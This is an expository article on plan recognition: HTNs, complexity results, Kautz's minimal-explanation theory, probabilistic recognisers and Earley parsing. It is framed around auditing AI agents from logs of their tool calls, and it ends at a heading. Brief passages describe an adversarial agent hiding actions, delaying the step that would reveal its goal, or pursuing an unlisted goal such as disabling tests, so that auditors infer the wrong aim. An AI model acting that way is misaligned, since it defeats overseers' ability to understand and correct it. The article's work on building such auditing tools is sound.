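# Inferring an Agent's Hierarchical Plan from Its Actions: Computational Complexity, Tractable Plan Libraries and the Auditing of AI Agents

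## The plan recognition problem and the terms needed to state it

Plan recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a sequence of observed actions and working out how those actions fit together as steps towards it. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s. It arises, for example, when a tutoring program follows a student's clicks or a security team watches an intruder move through a network. The observer starts with what Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, calls an "impoverished and fragmented description" of some actions, and has to infer a much richer description that includes the goal and the steps still to come.

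The input to plan recognition is a log, which lists an agent's observed actions in order, and the observer's knowledge of how such agents behave. The output is a goal and a structure that links the actions to it. Suppose a log records that a coding assistant listed the files in a folder, read one, changed it and ran the tests. One solution is the goal of repairing a fault, with a structure in which the listing and reading form an inspection that had to come before the change.

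Goal recognition is a narrower task than plan recognition, since it only identifies which of a list of candidate goals the agent has. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, consider it the better choice where speed matters and the detailed plan does not. Activity recognition works at a lower level. It divides noisy data such as video, accelerometer readings or GPS traces into segments and labels each one ("walking", "washing dishes"). Plan recognition can then use those labels as input. According to Freedman and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, activity recognition identifies what the agent is doing at the moment, while plan recognition identifies what it is doing overall. The boundary depends on the level of description. In an example from Van-Horenbeke and Peer, going to the bakery is an action for someone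 who wants bread, and a goal for someone who is just opening the front door. An observer therefore has to decide beforehand which steps count as elementary.

Planning is the reverse of plan recognition. A planner receives a model of the world, a starting situation and a goal, and produces actions that lead from the start to the goal. It can return any plan that works, but a recogniser has to find the plan the agent is following, and several may fit what it has seen so far. *Advances in Goal, Plan and Activity Recognition* (Vered, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recogniser also needs more information than a planner, because it has to represent both the observer's own knowledge and the observer's beliefs about what the agent knows.

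The plan recognition problem depends on the agent's attitude to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent acts without regard to the observer and may not know there is one. In intended recognition, the agent wants the observer to understand, and the observer can assume that it arranges its actions to make its purpose clear. In adversarial recognition, the agent hides some of its actions or performs others to confuse the observer. *Models of Intervention* gives an example from computer security, in which the recogniser has to estimate an intruder's plan from a log with deliberate gaps. Kautz limited his theory to keyhole recognition, with agents that make no mistakes and observers who know every possible plan. An auditor may be trying to find out, among other things, which of these attitudes an AI agent has towards the auditor.

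### Actions, tasks, methods and an example library

An action is a step that the agent carries out directly and that can appear in a log, such as one tool call. A task is a step that the agent can carry out only through smaller tasks or actions. A method is a rule for breaking a task into parts, with any constraints on their order. A task may have several methods, so the agent can carry out the same task in different ways. In an example from *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024), a person going to work may leave the house by the stairs or the elevator but must leave before travelling. A goal is a task that the agent pursues for its own sake. The plan library is the set of all goals, tasks and methods that the observer assumes the agent may use.

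A very small plan library can illustrate most of the difficulties. The agent is a program that works on a folder of files and has two possible goals, REPAIR and REPORT.

| Task | Method |
|---|---|
| REPAIR | INSPECT, then edit, then test |
| REPORT | INSPECT, then send |
| INSPECT (first method) | list, then read |
| INSPECT (second method) | read |

Words in capitals are tasks and words in lowercase are actions. The action list shows which files exist, read opens one, edit changes it, test runs the program's tests, and send passes a message to somebody. The library allows exactly four complete plans. The plans for REPAIR are "list, read, edit, test" and "read, edit, test", and the plans for REPORT are "list, read, send" and "read, send".

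Suppose the agent has one goal and the log so far is "list, read". Both goals fit equally well, because both begin with INSPECT, which the agent has just finished. If the log grows to "list, read, edit, test", only REPAIR fits, since no plan for REPORT contains edit or test.

An explanation of a log is a choice of goals and methods that accounts for every action in it. We can draw an explanation as a tree, which is how *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022) defines a plan. For the four-action log, the root REPAIR branches into INSPECT, edit and test, and INSPECT branches into list and read. The log "list, read" has two such trees, both incomplete. In the tree for REPAIR the agent has yet to edit and test, and in the tree for REPORT it has yet to send.

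The loose ends separate two computational problems. Plan verification means deciding whether the library's methods can produce a complete action sequence from a given task. Prefix recognition means deciding whether a log can be the beginning of a valid plan that the agent has not yet finished. For both goals, the log "list, read" fails plan verification but passes prefix recognition. An observer who cannot tell whether the agent has stopped or only paused does not know which problem to solve.

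All of this assumes that the library is complete. Kautz acknowledges that his approach therefore suits stereotypical behaviour, where a designer can write down in advance every way of reaching a goal, but not unique or idiosyncratic behaviour. If an agent with a single goal produces the log "list, read, send, edit", an observer using the example library has no explanation for it. The designer also partly chooses which actions count as goals and which are only steps. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, found a sharp distinction unrealistic in their work on industrial control, where operators with nothing else to do often glance at a reading for its own sake. A program may likewise list a folder for no further purpose.

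### Order and recursion

The example library is totally ordered, meaning that every method fixes the order of all its steps. In a partially ordered library, some steps of a method may occur in any order, or the agent may interleave them. Goldman and colleagues describe a space station whose crew can save power by opening an access panel and then switching off two experiments in either order. Those two orders are easy to list, but a method with ten unconstrained steps has 3,628,800.

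Interleaving can also hide which actions belong to the same task. For example, a method might consist of two INSPECT tasks, for two different folders, with no order between them, and the agent might do each as "list, read". The four steps can be interleaved in six ways. If the log records only the names of the actions, two of these appear as "list, read, list, read" and the other four as "list, list, read, read". An observer who sees the second sequence cannot tell which read belongs with which list.

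A library is recursive if a task can appear again inside its own decomposition. The example library is not recursive, but adding a method that decomposes INSPECT into a read followed by another INSPECT would make it so. The agent could then open any number of files before it edits or sends, and the library's five rules would describe infinitely many plans.

### Hierarchical task networks

The standard formalism for plan libraries is the hierarchical task network (HTN), which comes from planning research. HTN researchers call actions "primitive tasks" and tasks that need breaking down "compound tasks". *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) defines a task network as a triple (T, ≺, α). T is a set of task occurrences, ≺ is a partial order on them, and α gives each occurrence its name, so that a task such as *read* can appear twice in the same plan. A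 method pairs a compound task with a network that may replace it.

Decomposing an occurrence of a task replaces it with a fresh copy of the method's network. Whatever had to come before the removed task must now come before every new step, and likewise for whatever had to come after. The process repeats until only actions are left. In the example, REPAIR becomes INSPECT ≺ edit ≺ test, which becomes list ≺ read ≺ edit ≺ test.

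HTNs add something that the example library lacks. An action may have preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. A state s is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action a is possible in s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action removes and add(a) those it adds. Let edit require "contents known", add "file changed" and remove "tests passed". In the state {contents known, tests passed} the agent can edit, and the result is {contents known, file changed}. In a state without "contents known" it cannot edit at all.

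In an HTN problem, the methods must therefore generate the solution from the initial task, and the solution's actions must be executable in some order that the network permits. Classical planning has no methods, so any executable sequence that reaches the goal is a solution. Many plan libraries in recognition research, including those that Mirsky and colleagues compare, leave out preconditions and effects, as does the example library.

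### What the complexity classes mean

Computational complexity theory classifies problems, such as an observer's search for an explanation, by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the input size n. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm never needs more than about n<sup>k</sup> steps, for a fixed k. Computer scientists treat polynomial-time algorithms as efficient because their running times grow much more slowly than exponential ones. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs n² steps handles an input of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second. An algorithm that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps takes about 13 days at size 50 and about 40 trillion years at size 100.

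Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. *Computational Complexity* (Mole, 2025) gives the example of a large jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but can be checked at a glance once finished. "Complete" means that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into this one, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for them all. Most researchers think no such method exists.

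PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomially growing memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those it can solve in time that grows as 2 to the power of a polynomial. The encyclopedia entry *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of deciding whether White can force a win in chess on an n-by-n board. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, even with unlimited time and memory. Planning with HTNs can be undecidable. Behnke and colleagues note that whether a plan exists is in general only semi-decidable, which means that a search will succeed if there is a plan but may run forever if there is none.

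The outlook is better for fixed-parameter tractable problems. Such a problem has an algorithm that runs in time at most f(k) · n<sup>c</sup>, where k measures some chosen feature of the input, n is the input's size, c is a constant, and f can grow arbitrarily fast. Because the fast growth depends only on k, large inputs remain manageable as long as k is small. For a plan library, k could be the number of steps that a method leaves unordered, though one has to prove whether a given choice of k helps.

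These statements all describe the worst case as inputs grow. The running time at size n is the longest that the algorithm takes on any input of that size, so a hardness result does not establish how difficult typical inputs are. Mole gives the example of Tetris, where certain questions are hard because difficult logic puzzles can be encoded as sequences of blocks. This has little bearing on the random sequences that players meet. Logs from real agents may or may not be similarly easy. Behnke and colleagues measure input size by counting the planning problem, including its methods, as well as the plan to be verified, so the input can be large even for a short log if the library is large.

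### A short history

Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, described the task as inferring an actor's goal and organising the actions into a plan structure, and presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people do this when watching others. In 1986 Kautz and Allen formulated the problem in logic as finding the smallest set of top-level actions that accounts for the observations, and Goldman and colleagues credit them with framing the discussion since. Vilain in 1990 connected limited cases of their theory with parsing, the analysis of a sentence by the rules of a grammar, and Geib and Goldman later drew on parsing for their recogniser PHATT. Planning researchers had meanwhile developed HTNs, an idea that Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, trace to a 1975 program called NOAH. In 2015 Behnke, Höller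 and Biundo used results about HTNs to establish how hard plan recognition is. Three years later Höller and colleagues turned recognition into an HTN planning problem, with a program that accepts or rejects each candidate goal. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, instead assigned each goal a probability.

### The auditor's question

Someone who audits an AI agent is in the position of the observer, trying to infer from a log of tool calls what the calls were for. The search for an explanation may take too long, in which case a faster algorithm or a simpler plan library could help. Or the log may not contain enough information to identify the goal, in which case more computation won't help, though observing another action might. This second problem arises with "list, read", where there are only four plans to search but both goals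 fit the observed actions. What can an auditor conclude about an AI agent's aims from its logged tool calls, and when the auditor can conclude very little, is the cause the difficulty of the computation or a lack of information in the log?

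## Explanations of a log: how they are defined, counted and ranked

Most logs have more than one explanation, so an observer needs a way to choose among them. Kautz proposed assuming that the plan library is complete and accepting the explanation with the fewest top-level goals.

His example library has four goals: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting means getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank means getting a gun and going to a bank. Hiking requires only the trip to the woods, and cashing a cheque only the trip to the bank. The library's rules only allow inference from goals to actions. For example, if there is a robbery, somebody gets a gun. So when an observer sees someone get a gun, the rules don't imply that this person will either hunt or rob a bank, though that conclusion seems reasonable.

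Kautz closes this gap by assuming that the library lists every larger task to which an action can belong. For the gun, this gives

GetGun(x) ⊃ [∃y. Hunt(y) ∧ x = s₁(y)] ∨ [∃y. RobBank(y) ∧ x = s₁(y)],

where s₁(y) stands for the first step of y. In words, whenever someone gets a gun, it is the first step of a hunt or of a robbery. The observer can now reason by elimination, and the conclusion follows by ordinary deduction. In the library with the goals REPAIR and REPORT, the same assumption lets an observer who sees an edit deduce REPAIR, because no plan for REPORT contains one. The deduction is only as good as the list of goals. If the designer left out a third goal, such as disabling the tests, an agent pursuing it might produce the same edit, and the observer would deduce REPAIR with the same certainty.

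Under completeness alone, several actions can fit together in more than one way. If the person with the gun then goes to a bank, the explanation could be one robbery, a hunting trip plus cashing a cheque, or two separate robberies, each half done. Kautz therefore also assumes that there are as few goals as possible. The observer tries to fit everything under one goal, allows two only if one leads to a contradiction, and so on. Here one goal is enough, so the observer concludes that it is a robbery. When several explanations tie, the observer may conclude only what they have in common. For example, if a cook is making either spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto, the observer may conclude only that the cook is making spaghetti. Two goals may also share a step. The log "list, read, send, edit", which has no explanation under a single goal, could come from an agent that inspects a file once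 for both REPAIR and REPORT.

The rule gives the wrong answer for someone who cashes a cheque on the way to a hunting trip, a case Kautz himself mentions. Suppose that on a given day a person goes hunting with probability 0.05, cashes a cheque with probability 0.1 and robs a bank with probability 0.00001. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, the explanation with two goals has a probability of 0.005, which is 500 times that of the robbery. If an observer knows that there was no robbery and adds this fact, the rule yields the hunt and the cheque. Apart from such facts, the theory cannot represent one plan as more likely than another, and Kautz concedes that this makes it too weak for some purposes.

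The preference for fewer goals is separate from the rest of the theory. Kautz shows that his completeness assumptions are equivalent to circumscription, a technique in logic for assuming that nothing exists beyond what the known facts require. Circumscription discards a set of goals only if a proper subset of it would also explain the actions. It does not discard hunting and cashing a cheque in favour of a robbery, because the robbery is not one of those two goals. An observer can therefore keep the deductive part of the theory and choose between explanations in some other way.

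Finding the fewest goals that explain a log is also computationally hard. It closely resembles set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item on a list. Kautz compares it to a model of medical diagnosis in which a doctor looks for the smallest set of diseases that covers a patient's symptoms. In plan recognition, the items are the observed actions, and each set contains the actions that one goal can explain. Suppose a log contains six different actions, and the library has a goal A that explains actions 1, 2, 3 and 4, a goal B that explains 1, 2 and 5, and a goal C that explains 3, 4 and 6. An observer who starts with the goal that explains the most actions will choose A and then need both B and C to explain actions 5 and 6, even though B and C alone explain all six.

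Deciding whether k sets suffice is NP-complete, and one can write any set cover problem as a plan library of this kind, with unordered steps and unfinished plans allowed. The problem is hard only because the explanation must be the smallest. The observer can trivially find some explanation of such a log by giving every action its own goal.

### Counting explanations

An observer could instead keep every explanation and rank them afterwards. *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (Geib, 2004) examines how much work this takes by counting the explanations that any complete algorithm, one that overlooks none, has to consider, and estimates how the number grows with each new observation. The growth depends chiefly on how many unordered steps can begin a plan and how many actions occur in more than one place in the library.

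Repeated actions can make the number of explanations grow exponentially. Every plan in the example library contains exactly one read, and a plan for either goal may begin with that read. Suppose the log consists of n reads, and no read can serve two plans at once. Each read must then have started a new plan, which may be for REPAIR or for REPORT. The log therefore has 2<sup>n</sup> explanations, which is 1,024 for ten reads and more than a billion for thirty. Kautz's rule does not eliminate any of them, because they all have exactly n goals.

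If an edit follows the ten reads, it must belong to one of the ten plans. That plan must be a REPAIR, but the other nine remain open, so there are 10 × 2<sup>9</sup> = 5,120 explanations. If the log also records which file each call touched, and each plan concerns one file, the edit belongs with the read of the same file and the number falls to 512. Kautz uses such details in an example about an operating system. A user copies the file foo to bar, copies jack to sprat, and deletes foo. From the command names alone, the deletion could go with either copy. From the file names, the observer can match it to the first copy and conclude that the user has renamed foo by copying it and deleting the original, and has not finished with jack.

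When a method doesn't fix which step comes first, a log can have more explanations, because it is unclear how many plans the actions belong to. Suppose a goal has ten different steps and a log contains each of them once, in the order in which the method lists them. If the method requires this order, only the first step can begin a plan, so all ten actions belong to one plan and there is one explanation. If the steps are unordered, any of them can begin a plan, so each of the 115,975 ways of dividing the ten actions into groups is an explanation, with one plan per group. Kautz gives the worst case for grouping n observations as of the order of 2<sup>n</sup>, which is too low for this library. He suggests assuming that each new action continues the most recently active plan that can include it, which keeps the number of hypotheses proportional to n. An agent that switches between similar jobs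 could easily mislead an observer who relies on this assumption.

These counts set a minimum running time for any algorithm that lists explanations one by one, but they do not show that recognition, which only requires deciding whether an explanation exists, is hard. An observer can tell at once that the log of ten reads has an explanation, and can describe all 1,024 by saying that each read begins either a REPAIR or a REPORT. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* shows more generally that recognition takes time polynomial in the size of the library and the log when there is a single agent whose plans form a context-free language, the kind that ordinary grammars generate. This holds even though some of these grammars allow exponentially many explanations of the same log.

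### Ranking explanations by probability

An observer who has some idea of how likely each goal is can combine it with the log by Bayes' rule:

P(g | o) = P(o | g) · P(g) / Σ<sub>g′</sub> P(o | g′) · P(g′).

Here P(g) is the prior, the probability of goal g before the observer has seen anything. The likelihood P(o | g) is the probability of the log o if the goal is g. The sum runs over all candidate goals, and the result, P(g | o), is the posterior.

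Take the example library and an agent with one goal, and let the prior be 0.9 for REPAIR and 0.1 for REPORT. Suppose that under either goal the agent lists the folder before reading in half of all cases. The first two actions are "list, read". Their likelihood is 0.5 under both goals, so the posterior for REPAIR is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

which is the prior again. If the next action is send, the likelihood under REPAIR drops to zero and REPORT becomes certain, although it started at only 0.1. An auditor who reports "90% REPAIR" after the first two actions has learned nothing from the log.

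Shared steps do carry information about the goal if the agent performs them differently for different goals. If it lists the folder first in 80% of repairs but in 20% of reports, the same two actions raise the probability of REPAIR from 0.9 to about 0.97. But the observer must know these frequencies, and an ordinary plan library does not contain them.

Goldman and colleagues point out that Bayesian inference preserves the preference for small explanations when the individual hypotheses are equally likely. If every goal has a prior probability of 0.01, one goal is about a hundred times as likely as two independent ones. In work first published in 1999, they derived the likelihood from a model of how an agent carries out its plans. The agent first chooses its goals, which determine a *pending set* of all the actions it could perform next. It picks an action from this set, removes it, adds any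 actions that have become possible, and picks again. The observer needs the probability that the agent adopts each goal, chooses each method, and picks each pending action. The probability of adopting a goal may depend on circumstances. For example, a drop in the oxygen level can make the goal of raising it more likely. In most of their examples, all methods are equally likely and so are all pending actions.

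With this model, an observer can learn from actions that do not occur. In Goldman and colleagues' space station example, two plans begin with opening panel 1 and starting generator B. The plan to increase the power supply is then complete, but the plan to raise the oxygen level still requires the operator to start the oxygen generator. The table gives the probability of each goal as the operator turns to the temperature instead of starting the oxygen generator. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because the operator may have both goals.

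| Latest action | Increase power | Raise oxygen level |
|---|---|---|
| start generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| check temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| raise thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

Each time the operator does something other than start the oxygen generator, it becomes less likely that starting it was in the pending set. The calculation assumes that the operator picks pending actions at random. If an agent deliberately postpones the step that would reveal its goal, the observer becomes more confident of the wrong goal.

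Goldman and colleagues also distinguish what the agent does from what a helper does on its behalf. In one example, the observer assigns plan p a probability of 0.67 after the first action, and only p would lead the agent to perform action b next. Plan p becomes certain if the agent performs b, but its probability stays at 0.67 if an assistance system performs b instead.

A recogniser called PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker) put these ideas into practice. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, describe its procedure. PHATT works through the log from the beginning and extends its explanations one action at a time. If a new action fits into an explanation in several ways, by continuing one of the open plans or starting another, PHATT makes a copy of the explanation for each. The probability of an explanation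 e together with the log is

P(e, o) = ∏ P(goal) · ∏ P(methods chosen) · ∏ 1/(number of ways to continue).

The first product is over the goals in e. The other two are over the observed actions, and the last one reflects the assumption that the agent picks at random. The probability of a goal is the sum of P(e, o) over the explanations that contain it, divided by the sum over all explanations.

This procedure needs the complete list, so ten reads in the example library require 1,024 copies. Yappr, a faster successor by Geib and colleagues, stores only the unfinished part of each plan but still makes a copy for every possibility. In simple cases, an observer can calculate a probability without the list. For example, if each of the ten reads independently begins a REPORT with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%.

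Probabilistic grammars allow similar shortcuts for more complicated libraries. Such a grammar is a set of rules for building sequences, with a probability attached to each rule. In *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000), Pynadath and Wellman let these probabilities depend on the state of the world and of the agent, so that a driver is less likely to overtake just before the intended exit. After each observation, their algorithm updates separate probabilities for each level of the plan hierarchy, rather than one for every combination of plans across the levels. Their model of highway traffic has 40 rules and about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible states. A dynamic Bayesian network, a standard method, would have needed a table with more than 10<sup>25</sup> entries, whereas their algorithm took one second per update.

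Pynadath and Wellman achieved this speed by accepting restrictions. Every rule has to fix the order of its steps, so a task with unordered steps needs a separate rule for each order. The algorithm also cannot use direct evidence about a plan, such as a driver's radio message about a lane change, because such evidence would create dependencies that the algorithm ignores. The running time grows with the square of the number of states that fit the observations. The traffic model had only 18 such states, but their number grows exponentially with the number of features that the observer cannot see, including preferences and beliefs. Pynadath and Wellman reported how fast the algorithm ran but did not measure how often it was right.

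### A probabilistic model for hierarchical task networks

PHATT's plan library has no preconditions or effects. Zhang and colleagues brought probabilities to HTNs, which have both, with a model in three stages.

In the first stage, the agent breaks its goal down into actions by choosing a method for each task. It chooses method m for task X with probability

P(m | X) = exp(−β c(m)) / Σ<sub>m′</sub> exp(−β c(m′)),

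where the sum runs over all the methods for X. The cost c(m) can be the number of steps in the method, and a larger β means that the agent favours cheap methods more strongly. With β = 1 and this cost, the agent in the example library would carry out INSPECT by reading alone with probability 0.73, and by listing and reading with probability 0.27. The probability of the resulting network of actions, N, is the product of the probabilities of all the choices.

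The agent then puts the actions in order. At each step t it picks at random from the set A<sub>t</sub> of actions whose predecessors are complete and whose preconditions hold, so a sequence π has probability ∏ 1/|A<sub>t</sub>|. In the earlier example of two unordered INSPECT tasks, four of the six interleavings produce the log "list, list, read, read". That log has probability 1/2, not 2/3, because after the first list the agent is equally likely to complete that task or start the other.

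The third stage describes what the observer sees. The log may end before the plan does, so the model adds up the possibilities for the number t of actions that the agent has performed so far:

P(o | π) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(t | π) · P(o | first t actions of π).

If the observer sees every action, the only value of t that contributes is the length of the log. If some actions are missing, the log must match some of the first t actions, in order, and in the model each action has a fixed probability of being detected.

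The factor P(t | π) complicates the earlier result about shared steps. Suppose that all stopping points are equally likely. A plan of four actions has five stopping points, including the one before the first action, and a plan of three has four. After "list, read", the likelihoods of REPAIR and REPORT are therefore in the ratio 1/5 to 1/4. Equal priors become posteriors of 4/9 and 5/9 entirely because of the assumption about when logs end, since both goals fit the actions equally well. An observer who watches the agent live and knows that it has performed exactly two actions should not make this assumption, and the posterior then equals the prior.

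The likelihood of a log under a goal is the total probability of all the networks and sequences that fit the log, divided by the total for all those that the agent can execute. Both sums have too many terms to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace the first with the term for the best plan that fits the log and the second with the term for the best plan overall. A goal scores well if an agent with that goal would have had little reason to act otherwise.

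Suppose the first of two goals has plans that cost 2 and 5, the second has one plan that costs 6, and the log rules out the plan that costs 2. A recogniser that picks the goal with the lowest-cost matching plan will choose the first. But an agent with the first goal would have rejected a plan with a much lower cost, while an agent with the second had no alternative. If each extra unit of cost divides a plan's likelihood by e, as in a simplified version of the model that Zhang and colleagues also tested, and the priors are equal, the second goal has a probability of about 95%.

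In practice, they obtain both plans from an existing HTN planner. The planner minimizes an objective function, so the plan it returns is not always the most probable one. Running it twice for every goal would take too long when there are many goals, so they first collect up to K candidate goals by repeatedly finding a plan that fits the log and has a low objective value, then excluding its goal. The posterior covers only these candidates.

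Their main benchmark, Kitchen, has more than 1,000 possible goals, which combine 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. They set K to 5 and gave all methods the same cost. For comparison, they used the 2018 recogniser by Höller and colleagues, which returns a single goal. The figures below are percentages of test cases, and the columns give the share of the plan the agent had carried out.

| | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
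|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All actions visible* | | | | |
| Three-stage model, first choice correct | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Simplified model, first choice correct | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.3 |
| 2018 recogniser correct | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| True goal among the candidates | 22.3 | 72.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| *A fifth of the actions missing* | | | | |
| Three-stage model, first choice correct | 4.9 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
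| 2018 recogniser correct | 4.0 | 22.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 |

When all actions are visible, the three-stage model does better than the older recogniser in the first half of a plan and worse later on. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later deficit to the test logs, which planners generated as minimum-cost plans, whereas their model does not assume that agents minimise cost. They also report large gains when the true goal only has to be among the model's top three or five, but this compares several guesses with the older recogniser's single guess. The extra computation raised the average time per case from 5.1 to 23.9 seconds.

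The early posteriors are unreliable. When the agent has carried out 20% of its plan, the true goal is missing from the list of candidates in about 78% of cases, and the posterior then divides all the probability among wrong goals. A faster planner could consider more candidates but would not remove the ambiguity. Even after 80% of the plan, with every action visible, an average of 3.1 goals fitted the log, because many meals begin with the same long sequence of steps.

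Plans for different goals diverge much sooner in the second benchmark, Monroe, which has 10 goal types and whose plans average 9.6 actions. After 10% of the plan, or about one action, the true goal was among the model's top three in 65% of cases, while the older recogniser was right in 30%. Both reached 100% after 30% of the plan. Zhang and colleagues removed some problems on which the older recogniser needed more than 500 seconds, so these results do not cover the slowest cases.

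They also tested what happens when an agent does something unrelated to its goal. They took a log of someone cooking spaghetti carbonara and inserted a single action, adding milk to a second pot. The 2018 recogniser returned an explanation in which the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the inserted action was adding spaghetti to a third pot, it returned no explanation. Kautz had suggested an extra goal called Error, to which any action may belong. Zhang and colleagues instead allow unrelated actions in the second stage of their model, where each one lowers the likelihood without reducing it to zero. They proved this property but could not test it, because they had no planner that could insert actions from outside the methods.

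## Libraries with fixed step order: recognition by parsing

An observer who lists explanations one at a time may have to list a billion for a log of thirty actions. Researchers in natural-language parsing had already faced this problem, because a long sentence can have a huge number of grammatical analyses, and had found algorithms that store them all compactly. Vilain's *Getting Serious About Parsing Plans* (1990) applied these algorithms to plan recognition. They work if the library is totally ordered and the agent finishes each plan before starting another.

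Vilain translated the plan library into a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols. A non-terminal is a symbol that some rule can replace, such as "noun phrase". A terminal is a word, which no rule replaces. In the translation, tasks become non-terminals, methods become rules and actions become words. The example library turns into six rules, where GOAL is a new symbol from which every plan starts:

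- GOAL → REPAIR
- GOAL → REPORT
- REPAIR → INSPECT edit test
- REPORT → INSPECT send
- INSPECT → list read
- INSPECT → read

The log "list, read, edit, test" is a sentence of this grammar, and its parse tree is its explanation. Deciding whether a log is a complete plan for one of the goals is therefore the same problem as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. A rule with a single symbol on the right can also express that one plan is a kind of another, for example that making spaghetti pesto is a kind of making spaghetti. Geib and Steedman (2007), in *On Natural Language Processing and Plan Recognition*, apply this translation to HTNs and attach each action's effects to its symbol as extra features.

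### Earley's algorithm

Jay Earley's 1970 parser works with any context-free grammar. It reads the log from left to right and fills in a chart with a set of entries for each position. Each entry consists of a rule with a dot in it and the position where the rule began. As *Generalized Earley Parser* (2018) explains, the parser has matched the symbols before the dot and still has to match those after it.

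The parser repeats three steps until they yield nothing new, and it never adds the same entry twice.

- *Predict.* If the dot stands before a task, add all the methods for this task, with the dot at the beginning and the current position as their start.
- *Scan.* If the dot stands before an action and the log continues with that action, copy the entry to the next position and move the dot past the action.
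- *Complete.* If the dot has reached the end of a rule, the task on its left is finished. Go back to the position where the rule began, find the entries there with the dot before this task, and copy them to the current position with the dot moved past it.

For the log "list, read, edit, test", the parser produces the following chart. Every rule in it begins at position 0.

| Position | Latest action | Entries |
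|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | GOAL → • REPAIR<br>GOAL → • REPORT<br>REPAIR → • INSPECT edit test<br>REPORT → • INSPECT send<br>INSPECT → • list read<br>INSPECT → • read |
| 1 | list | INSPECT → list • read |
| 2 | read | INSPECT → list read •<br>REPAIR → INSPECT • edit test<br>REPORT → INSPECT • send |
| 3 | edit | REPAIR → INSPECT edit • test |
| 4 | test | REPAIR → INSPECT edit test •<br>GOAL → REPAIR • |

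At position 0 the parser has read nothing, so all the entries come from predictions. The action `list` matches only one of them. After `read`, INSPECT is finished, and the completion step moves the dot past it in both REPAIR and REPORT. The action `edit` then matches only REPAIR, and at position 4 the finished GOAL shows that the log is a complete plan.

The parser analyses the inspection only once, although it could belong to either goal. The chart contains a single copy of this branch, which both explanations of "list, read" share.

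The saving grows with the number of explanations. Suppose a SESSION consists of one or more JOBs in a row, and a JOB is either a CHECK or a SUMMARY, each of which is a single read. Thirty reads then have 2<sup>30</sup> explanations, or more than a billion. If the rules for repetition are SESSION → JOB and SESSION → SESSION JOB, the chart starts with six entries and gains ten with each read, for a total of 306. Pantůčková, Ondrčková and Barták (2024), in *Using Earley Parser for Verification of Totally Ordered Hierarchical Plans*, describe how to recover the explanations from such a chart. They arrange it as a tree in which each explanation uses one method for each task and includes every part of that method. In the example, this leaves thirty independent choices between CHECK and SUMMARY. The chart saves time but adds no information, so the observer still cannot tell what any of the reads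 was for.

Pynadath and Wellman objected that typical probabilistic parsers need the complete sequence, but most questions about plans come up while the agent is still acting. Earley's chart partly solves this problem. If every task in the library can be finished, position i has entries exactly when the first i actions can begin a plan. At position 2, an observer can see that both goals remain possible and that the next action must be edit or send. The observer would have to calculate the probabilities of the two goals separately.

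### The running time

Let D be the number of dotted rules, counting every place a dot can go in every rule of the grammar. A rule with k symbols on the right has k + 1 places for the dot, so the example grammar has 16 dotted rules. Each entry at position i combines a dotted rule with one of i + 1 starting positions, so there are at most D(i + 1) entries at that position, however many explanations the log has.

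The completion step takes the most time. For each earlier position j, at most D rules can begin at j and end at i. The parser may have to compare each of them with all the entries at j, of which there are at most D(j + 1). The total number of comparisons for a log of n actions is then at most about

Σ<sub>i ≤ n</sub> Σ<sub>j ≤ i</sub> D · D(j + 1) ≈ D²n³/6,

so the running time is at worst proportional to D²n³. Vilain gave this bound for plan recognition, and bounded D in turn by the number of plan types times the length of the longest method. If the log doubles in length, the bound grows by a factor of eight.

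Parsing takes the worst-case time only when the grammar is highly ambiguous. According to *Generalized Earley Parser*, the time grows only as n² if no sentence has more than one parse. It grows in proportion to n for almost all grammars in which a parser can choose the right rule by looking a fixed number of symbols ahead.

The bound also holds if the observer is unsure what some of the actions were. In the scanning step, the parser can check the symbol after the dot against a set of possible actions instead of one. Suppose the log is "list or read, edit, test". After the first action, the chart contains both INSPECT → list • read and INSPECT → read •. Only the second leads to an entry that allows an edit, so the first action must have been a read. If the observer knows that an inspection took place but not how, the parser can treat INSPECT as a word. In both cases each position still has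 at most D(i + 1) entries, because an entry does not record which possible action it matched.

### Hierarchical task networks with a fixed order

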